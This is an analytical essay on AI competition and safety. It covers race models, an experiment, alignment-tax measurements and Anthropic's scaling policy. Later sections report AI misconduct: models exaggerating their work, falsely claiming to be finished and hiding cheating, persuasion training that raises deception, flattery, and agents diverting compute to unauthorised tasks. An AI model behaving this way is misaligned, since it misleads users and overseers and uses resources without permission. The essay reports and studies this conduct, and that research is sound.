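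risk / (1 − risk) = απ(N − 1) / (N²(1 + π/N))

unless even the loosest technology would be less dangerous than that. Let the prize be worth a tenth of what survival is worth, so π = 0.1. Two players then face a 6.7% chance of catastrophe when α is 3 and 41.7% when α is 30. In the second case each of them accepts a 41.7% chance of losing everything for at best an even chance of a minor prize. Both would be far better off if nobody competed.

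More players make this race safer. With α at 30, the risk falls to 32.0% for five players and 21.1% for ten, because a slight advantage is less likely to beat many rivals. Risk is highest with two players, provided that no player values winning more than survival. A single developer, with nobody to beat, would choose a safer level.

Under these equations, one ideal developer among rivals can raise the risk by restraining itself. With three players, the risk is 39.2%. If one of them restricts its technology so tightly that it has practically no chance of winning, the other two race each other and the risk rises to 41.7%. If there were only two players to begin with, the same restraint would leave the other without serious competition and make the world much safer.

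Polborn's result that everyone matches the most reckless player depends on the assumption that loosening safety standards adds no expense. If a more powerful system costs more to build, players who care much less about winning may keep stricter standards. His model also treats ten equally loose systems as no more dangerous than one, which resembles the five-developer example with fully linked failures.

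### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Polborn later co-wrote a paper with a different result, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). It models firms that want to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people over a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of coming first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings doom once it arrives.

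Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. Suppose an industry has 100 engineers. If two firms have 50 each, each firm might put 20 on speed and 30 on safety, while if five firms have 20 each, each might put 12 on speed and 8 on safety. The industry total would rise from 40 to 60 engineers on speed and fall from 60 to 40 on safety. These numbers are invented, but the shift is in the direction they derive.

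Below a critical number of firms, each can expect to benefit from reaching AGI. Above that number, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. The number of firms also determines whether extra resources help. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also lower the risk because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety, but with many firms they raise it. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda as saying that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support them.

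According to Dziuda, firms race even when the expected value is negative because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. Staying out therefore offers no protection, while taking part offers at least a chance of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to AGI, takes a similar view of delay, arguing that developers undervalue the option to wait because they regard coming second as a threat to their existence. It cites safety teams that major laboratories have shut down, though a company can close a team for other reasons.

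Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can benefit from credibly committing to a slower, safer course, because its rivals then slow down as well. This matches what happens in the two-team race when one team commits to total safety.

The two papers Polborn worked on reach different conclusions about extra competitors because they model different sources of danger. In the 2025 model, precautions use no resources, and the danger depends only on the least cautious competitor. In the 2026 model, engineers who work on speed can't work on safety. Neither model supports a general rule that more competitors make AI safer or more dangerous, but in both, two or more competitors are more dangerous than one.

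### The prize and the shared danger

In these models, developers hurry because whoever is ahead may win a prize and because a developer that causes a catastrophe bears only part of the loss. Gan (2026) tries to measure these two forces separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

His model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make models more capable. Going slower leaves more time to learn about safety before each step. A catastrophe at one lab would destroy the future profits of all three, but each lab considers only its own profits when it decides.

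| Case | Computing power each lab spends on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the level of the common rule | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the harm its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 6% |

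Racing labs finish the takeoff in 18 months, while labs under the common rule take 69. Gan explains the difference by how much an extra month must lower the accumulated hazard before a lab accepts the delay. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, which compensates for the labs' impatience. A racing lab requires 8.3 points: 0.25 for impatience, 0.5 because it ignores the other labs' losses, and about 7.5 because of the contest for the prize.

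Competition for the prize and each lab's failure to count all the harm it adds multiply each other's effect on risk. A lab that counts only a third of the loss will accept three times as much danger for the same advantage. The share of the risk attributed to the contest therefore depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points that a common rule would remove, or about nine tenths. But if each lab first has to count all the harm it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by only 27 points.

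Gan assumed the race rather than deriving it from data. The 75% figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend 50% on capability research. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap, averaged over the two orders of removal, down from 65%. If the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that 50% spending.

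Better practice at every developer could mean that each lab devotes more of its computing power to safety, or that the labs also follow a common rule on speed. Gan's figures for the two are far apart. If all three labs raise the share for safety from 5% to 25% but still choose their own speed, they race harder, and the risk falls only to 53.6%. With the same share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, since six companies promised safety controls and audits in it but set no limit on speed.

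### Restraint without an agreement

Labs in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it. Real companies can watch each other and change course, which may allow them to hold back without a formal agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, but only if the more advanced firm goes beyond the level that safety knowledge can handle.

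What the firms do depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead:

- When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, and the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown, because either one would gain by breaking away.
- When the danger is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Pacing here means that the firms advance no faster than safety does.
- When the danger is high, pacing is still an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens no longer is. Even a firm whose rival always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

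The boundaries depend on how profits respond to capability. Let α now be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Only racing survives when the effective hazard, a single number for the danger of racing, is below (1 − g)(α − β), and only pacing survives when it is above (1 − g)α.

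With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival will slow down too. If the firms start level and both pace, each can expect 0.40 per unit of its current profit, against 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down until a racing rival catches up and then starts racing again itself.

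Firms in the moderate range can race simply because each expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cutting safety whatever the other does. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but that doesn't rule out this kind of race.

Two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away. This requires each to see what the other is doing, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival learns of it. At moderate levels of danger, pacing may last if the delay is short but collapses if it is long, because a firm that breaks away can build too large a lead before its rival responds.

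Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. Teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to cut safety. When firms compete repeatedly, the same information makes restraint possible, because they can use it to reward and punish each other. How much openness helps therefore depends on whether developers can still react to what they learn.

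The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't care about the public, but fear of losing their own profits is enough to restrain them when the danger is high. When the danger is lower, that fear is not enough, even though a disaster could still be terrible for everyone else.

### When competition leaves safety alone

Competition doesn't always erode safety, as Grey and Segerie's example of drug companies illustrates. When a product harms its users and they can recognize the harm, a careful company gains customers from a careless one.

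Allan Dafoe, who wrote about structural risk with Zwetsloot, replies that the problem comes from harm to third parties. Buyers of a self-driving car will pay for a system that protects its passengers, but they have less reason to pay for one that protects pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase.

Suppose a developer could spend $10 million to remove a 1% chance of an accident that would cost $5 billion. The precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm. If the developer and its customers would bear all of that harm, the precaution is well worth its cost. If outsiders would bear 90% of it, the precaution saves the developer and its customers only $5 million, so it isn't worth $10 million to them, even if the developer has no rivals.

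Competition gives a developer another reason to skip a precaution. Suppose the precaution also delays the product, and the developer loses $45 million in profit to a competitor. Preventing $50 million of harm now costs the developer $55 million, so it would refuse even if it had to pay for the whole accident. The precaution is still worthwhile for society, because most of the lost profit goes to the competitor. Likewise, in Gan's model, making each lab account for everything its research adds to the industry's losses lowers the risk from 75% to 33%. That is still far above the 6% under a common rule, and even that rule covers only what the labs themselves stand to lose.

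A shared catastrophe harms the developer too, and in Polborn's model as much as anyone else. But neither careful companies nor customers who choose a safer supplier can escape it, so the market doesn't reward companies for preventing it, even if everyone fears it.

A large lead can also protect safety. When teams in *Racing to the Precipice* know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses complete safety once its lead over its closest rival is at least e. Fudenberg and Koh add that a leader will slow down only if safety isn't too far behind. If safety would take too long to catch up, the leader prefers to keep racing and keep its lead.

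Developers also gain little from cutting corners if safety barely reduces their chance of winning. In the no-information race, two teams with maximum enmity choose total safety once µ reaches 2. In Polborn's model, players choose tight restrictions when a stronger technology barely affects who wins. Whether the alignment tax on real AI systems is that low has to be measured.

Finally, labs have no reason to race if none of them can get ahead. Gan shows that if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish after delays and keep some research private. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, whom his model omits.

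### An experiment with paired players

These results all describe what calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

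A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player who had gone furthest received 100 units, or both received 50 if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

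Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and each player's general taste for risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The rules of the game may partly explain the first failure. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. If one of them switched to Unsafe for a single round, that player would win outright with 110.4 units, but in the 90% group would have a 10% chance of losing them. The expected payoff from switching is 99 units in the 90% group and 103 in the 60% group. Both are so far above 59 that the difference in risk between the groups hardly matters for that first switch.

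Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their rival had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe, the effect that gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis adjusts for each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. Being ahead didn't make players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival.

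Fernández Domingos and Han searched for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirmation in a new experiment. The analysis also can't establish that a rival's unsafe move causes the next one, since both players' choices depend on everything that happened earlier in their race.

They conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure. But every participant had a rival, and the competition was equally strong in all three groups, so the experiment couldn't measure how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition. Some players might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, because it paid more in every round. A group racing against a fixed target instead of a person would help separate the effect of competition from that of the higher payoff.

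The setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who had taken the risk. In the race models a disaster harms everyone, so being careful protects a player less and a careless player bears a smaller share of the harm. The participants were members of the public playing for small sums, 44% of them from South Africa, and none had a board, a regulator or a reputation to consider. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to rivals' risk-taking by taking risks themselves than that AI companies do.

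## Is the cost of safety a fact about the technology or about the market?

In most models of a race, precautions slow a developer down or weaken its system. If they did neither, competition would give developers no reason to skip them. The risk from competition therefore depends on how much speed or capability a developer loses by taking precautions (the alignment tax), as well as on whether it has rivals.

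### Two causes that only work together

Suppose the company in the six-month case adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe if it skips the extra testing. Suppose also that it skips the testing only if the testing takes time and a rival is close behind. The added risk in each situation is then:

| | No rivals | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is free | 0 | 0 |
| Safety is costly | 0 | 3 points |

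All 3 points would disappear if the test took only an afternoon, because the company would run it whatever its rival did. They would also disappear if the rival went bankrupt, because the company would then take its six months. Either change would remove only the risk that comes from competition. A company without rivals may still skip a slow or expensive precaution if outsiders would bear the harm, and a careless company may skip even one that takes no time or money.

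The technology and the market are each responsible for 100% of the 3 points if a cause's share is the risk that disappears when we remove it, and for none of them if its share is the risk it adds when the other cause is absent. Neither pair of shares adds up to 100%. Averaging the two answers gives half each, much as Gan averaged over the order in which he removed his two causes. But the average would also be half each if the risk were 30 points, so we learn nothing about either cause from it.

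In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Lewontin (1974) explained why such questions have no general answer. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, and he thought it just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from each.

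Researchers often answer a different question, which is how much of the variation in risk between cases is associated with each cause. Suppose there are ten countries. If safety is costly in all of them but developers have rivals in only five, all the variation is associated with rivalry. If instead every developer has rivals but safety is costly in only five, all the variation is associated with the cost of safety, although the two causes work exactly as before.

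Lewontin warned against using such figures to choose a remedy. Even if genetic differences account for all of a trait's variation in a population (a heritability of 1), a simple change in the environment could still alter the trait completely. Likewise, a quick safety test would remove the risk in all of the first ten countries, even though rivalry accounts for all the variation in risk among them.

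We can still ask how much the risk would fall if only one of the two causes changed. For the technological cause, the answer depends on how large the alignment tax is and whether engineers can shrink it.

### Measurements of the alignment tax

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported an encouraging early result for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work). The further training took 60, about 1.6% as much, and did more to make the model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

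At first the extra training made the model worse on several standard language tests. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training material reversed most of the losses, though InstructGPT still did worse than GPT-3 at translation and on two reading tests. The researchers called their method a "low-tax" technique and warned that developers might not adopt one with a high tax.

That finding concerned a 2022 language model and a kind of alignment, following instructions, that customers were already paying for. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. The low cost of teaching a model to do what users want therefore doesn't show that it would be cheap to make a powerful system safe when users want something harmful.

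In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a much larger cost in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They trained two versions of an open model, s1.1-32B, each on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable refusals. One version used the DirectRefusal dataset, in which a short, fixed piece of reasoning precedes each refusal, and the other used SafeChain, in which the reasoning is long. They then asked each version 1,000 new harmful questions and gave it three tests of mathematics and science.

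| Version of the model | Average score on the three tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

SafeChain halved the harmful answers but lowered test scores by 7 points. DirectRefusal removed nearly all of the harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The first 30-point reduction in harmful answers thus came with a 7-point drop in test scores, and the next 30 with a further 24-point drop, although the two datasets differ too much to put these results on a single curve.

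The drop in test scores also varied between models. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek reasoning model's science score by only 1 point and reduced its share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because a related model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled the DeepSeek model's own reasoning.

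They describe the tradeoff as seemingly unavoidable when developers train a model to reason first and to refuse afterwards. Later researchers have looked for ways around it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including a method that freezes the parts of the model most important for reasoning while the rest learns to refuse. *SAVeR²* (2026) rewards a model during training for safe behaviour that a program can check, aiming to preserve its general ability. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, so the tax is zero if performance does not drop.

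Surveys of this research disagree about whether some loss is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word "inevitably" in its definition of the safety tax and reports that even the better methods left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the experiments measure different things and don't justify assuming the loss is unavoidable. Huang's results favour the second view, since the tax ranges from 1 to 31 points depending on the method and the model, but they cover only refusals. Nobody can yet measure the safety tax for a system so capable that people cannot judge its work.

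### Capability, money and delay

Safety training can cost little and still greatly reduce a model's capability. Huang and colleagues trained their model on eight chips for about 10 minutes with DirectRefusal and about 15 with SafeChain. The computing cost was trivial, but the DirectRefusal run roughly halved the model's test score.

Engineers' time costs money as well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the difficulty of adopting a method as part of the tax, because developers are more likely to use a method that fits into their existing training. Its own method adds artificial text to the data a model first learns from. This requires no new algorithm and has only a marginal effect on general capability.

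None of these experiments measures delay. A company may need ten minutes to train a model to refuse but months to test whether the refusals hold up. In the six-month case, nearly the whole tax is waiting time, which better training methods would reduce only if they shortened the testing or made it less necessary.

The number of capability points a safety method removes and the number of months a safety test takes are facts about the technology at a given time. How much business the developer loses as a result depends on the market. A company whose model's capability score drops from 63% to 56% may lose customers to a rival whose model still scores 63%. A monopolist's customers have no rival to switch to, although some may use the weaker model less.

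Users can also bear part of the cost of safety. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines this cost as how much less useful safety training makes a model's answers to harmless questions, and compares it across languages. Speakers of a badly served language must put up with the less useful answers if they have only one provider, but if they have several, they can switch, and the developer risks losing them as users.

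The market also affects how much a lab loses by delaying. In Gan's model, an extra month of delay is about 33 times as hard for a lab to justify in a race as under a common rule. Measuring the alignment tax is therefore not enough to predict how strongly developers will resist it.

### How cautious developers lose ground

A developer that takes on the extra burden of making its systems safe may fall behind even if it never lowers its standards. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, begins his explanation with the number of organizations able to build powerful AI, which will grow over time unless someone prevents it. These organizations will differ in how dangerous they think AI is and how much risk they accept, so some probably won't be careful even if most are.

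He compares the problem to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the object's value. Similarly, the company that releases a dangerous model may be the one that most underestimated the danger. As with independent failures, the danger grows with the number of developers. If ten of them each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous design for a safe one, the chance that at least one releases it is 65%.

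Carlsmith then adds the alignment tax. If safety work uses resources that could have increased capability, developers that do less of it may improve their systems faster. Others may cut their own safety work to keep up. If they don't, the least cautious developers may increasingly have the most powerful systems.

An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. Two groups of developers start with equal shares of the market, and each year the less cautious group's business grows by a factor 10% larger than the cautious group's. If the cautious group's business doubles in a year, the other group's grows by a factor of 2.2. After t years the cautious group's share is 1/(1 + 1.1ᵗ). In this example, 0.5 in every 1,000 of the cautious group's systems fail dangerously, compared with 4 in every 1,000 of the other group's.

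| Years | Cautious group's share | Dangerous failures per 1,000 systems in the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 38% | 2.66 |
| 10 | 28% | 3.03 |
| 20 | 13% | 3.55 |

After ten years the average system is about a third more dangerous, even though every developer is as careful as it was at the start.

This result depends on a tax that slows growth every year. If the cautious group is instead delayed once, by six months, and both groups double in size each year, its share drops to 41% and stays there. If both grow tenfold each year, the same delay leaves it with 24%. Its share keeps shrinking only if the lag keeps growing, perhaps because each new model needs another six months of testing, or because lost sales leave less money for the next model. Most measurements of the tax compare one model before and after safety training, so they can't show whether the tax accumulates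 from one model to the next.

Selection also requires developers to differ. If every developer separately follows the same best practice, they all bear the same safety burden and none gains an advantage by being less careful. Carlsmith says that whether AI will follow this pattern is an empirical question. Responsible developers may also have more resources and attract more talented staff, which could outweigh what they spend on safety.

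### Models that learn to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win people over makes it less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. The models wrote two versions of each text. Another AI model played 20 members of the public, who commented on both versions and chose one.

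In one method of training, the model learned from the version that the majority preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards a further AI model checked the new messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
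|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. But the paper's summary makes the tradeoff look more regular than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

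The "increase in sales" also measures how much more often than chance (50%) the audience preferred the trained model's pitch. The audience had to choose one of two pitches and couldn't decline to buy. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. On the same task Llama won more often and became more truthful, while in sales Qwen became more deceptive and gained almost nothing. Deception was therefore a common by-product of the training, but winning didn't always require it.

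El and Zou attribute the harm to competition between sellers, candidates and influencers. Yet the training involves no rival company, since it only compares drafts from the same model. A monopolist could train its advertising the same way, because it too earns more when it persuades more people. If lies sell, honesty costs any seller money, and removing the rivals doesn't eliminate this risk, although it does in the two-by-two table.

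Rivalry may still matter, because a candidate without an opponent has little need to mislead voters. A monopolist can afford to lose a few sales for the sake of honesty, while a company in a price war might not survive the loss. One could separate the effect of rivalry from that of the sales goal itself by training the same model to make customers buy, once with a competing seller and once without.

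*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) compares how each of 12 leading models runs a business alone and among competitors, so differences between the models can't explain the outcome. But it tests only how competition affects a finished model, and a developer's rivals could also influence how the model is trained.

### Do customers reward alignment?

The opposing view is that competition makes AI safer because people want systems that do as they ask. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the pressure to release new models has given developers strong reasons to build better alignment tools. Its main evidence is an automated audit in which one AI model tries to provoke another into deception, sabotage and other misconduct, and a third scores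 the result. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while the models became more capable.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that the company's Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better in the audits than its models from May, and that Opus 4.5 did better again in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about the same level. Leike credits simple measures, such as extra training examples aimed at a particular fault.

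These results suggest that some kinds of safety have become cheap. They are weaker evidence that competition was responsible, because nobody observed the same developers without rivals. Rinehart calls Elon Musk's xAI "a different story altogether", though it competed in the same market. Competition alone was therefore not enough to produce the improvement at every developer.

The audits may also miss faults that matter in use. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often exaggerated what they had done, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and cheated on difficult tasks without saying so. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with unusually hard tasks that ran for a long time without supervision. The researcher sees about a 70% chance that these particular faults will become much rarer within a year, but doubts that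 commercial incentives alone will fix faults that are harder to measure.

Customers can only reward what they notice. A programmer whose assistant deletes files will look for another one, but a manager who can't judge a long report may prefer the model that makes poor work look good. Customers may even like a model's faults. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a model's ability and integrity more when it flattered and agreed with them, although such models can worsen people's judgment. A company that follows these preferences would make its model less honest.

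Carlsmith takes seriously the argument that commercial incentives favor safety. If engineers couldn't build a house-cleaning robot that avoided killing the cat, he writes, we should expect such robots to be hard to sell and few cats to be killed. Developers also have a lot to lose from accidents, as Boeing did when the 737 MAX crashes cost it about $20 billion directly. He worries more about a useful system that behaves well in every test, and so shows buyers no fault to avoid, but would seek power in some situation the tests didn't cover.

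A fault may cost the buyer nothing even if everyone can see it. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity from their owners' work to an unauthorised task. The owner has a reason to care about its own lost production, but no financial reason to consider any losses the diversion causes other firms, so it may invest more in AI than is good for society.

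The evidence from 2025 fits this distinction only partly. An assistant that deceives its user is a problem for the buyer, and deception scores fell, as the commercial argument predicts. But the audits also included requests for help with crime, where the customer wants the harm. Developers reduced some of these dangers too, so customers' demand for useful models can't explain all of the improvement. Developers may also have acted from conscience, from fear of regulators, or because the remedies cost little.

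If safety takes little enough money and effort, a developer doesn't need a reward for it. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, urges researchers to find safety methods so good that they become competitive advantages, because the world is only as safe as its least safe model. Even without an agreement between developers, such methods would remove the competitive reason to skip safety, but they would not remove indifference or malice. Leike notes that it would be easy to train a malicious version of Claude that was just as intelligent, so a developer that could align its model with no extra money or effort would still have to choose to do so.

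## Why did Anthropic separate its own commitments from what the whole industry must do?

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, that eleven other companies have since adopted similar plans and that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

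For more than two years, Anthropic described its scaling policy as a promise about its own models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its rivals were doing. A footnote contained an exception, and people still dispute how binding the promise was.

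Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. The policy now described a collective action problem, in which each company decides for itself but the outcome depends on all of them. If one developer paused to work on safety and the others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

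The policy now has a table with two columns of precautions. The company column lists what Anthropic, as one developer among rivals, plans to do regardless of what the others do. The industry column describes a coordinated field, listing what all frontier developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic doesn't promise to do this alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps both columns, one for the company's own commitments and one for what the whole industry must do. No later version seems to have appeared by 12 November, when Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the newest dated entry on the company's policy page was a risk report from August.

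For some dangers, Anthropic's own commitments are close to what it says the whole industry must do. It expects to keep meeting the industry standard for AI that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, and for the risk that a misaligned system sabotages an organization that relies on it. It makes no such forecast for AI that automates research.

### What the policy requires when AI automates research

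This row of the table covers AI that could replace large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research itself. It counts the threshold as met in either of two situations:

- its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost
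- AI progress has doubled or Anthropic expects it to, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

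| Danger | What Anthropic promises to do alone | What it says all frontier developers would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or theft by outsiders | Run ambitious security research projects, and become better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them | Even a team backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
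| Misuse by insiders | Keep records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour | Even employees with full access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing one |
| Models with dangerous goals | Assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings | The models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, even allowing for the chance that AI has manipulated the evidence |

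Anthropic also promises to publish its progress in risk reports, which at least one outside expert must review.

Most of Anthropic's commitments for itself are tasks, while the industry column describes results. Anthropic could finish every security project on its list and still have models that a foreign intelligence service could steal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company completed its goal for finding vulnerabilities. It had built an automated system, which it judged to have met the goal after comparing the system's findings with those of outside participants who tested the safeguards against biological weapons. This is useful progress, but an attacker with a state's resources may find vulnerabilities that both the system and the participants missed.

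The industry column refers to Security Level 4 for protection against theft. This standard, from the research organization RAND, is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model. But the security a developer needs depends partly on coordination. Anthropic notes that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't have to treat one another as potential thieves. An agreement could therefore lower the alignment tax and make developers more willing to accept it.

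This row became relevant in November 2026. Zinner reports that Anthropic told the American securities regulator on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress was already 1.97 times the baseline. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July.

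So Anthropic's own promises for this row now apply, but nobody has to meet the industry standard. The company says it is still working out what the determination implies.

### Three promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

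- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will match or exceed those competitors' safety overall, and delay until it can.
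- Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

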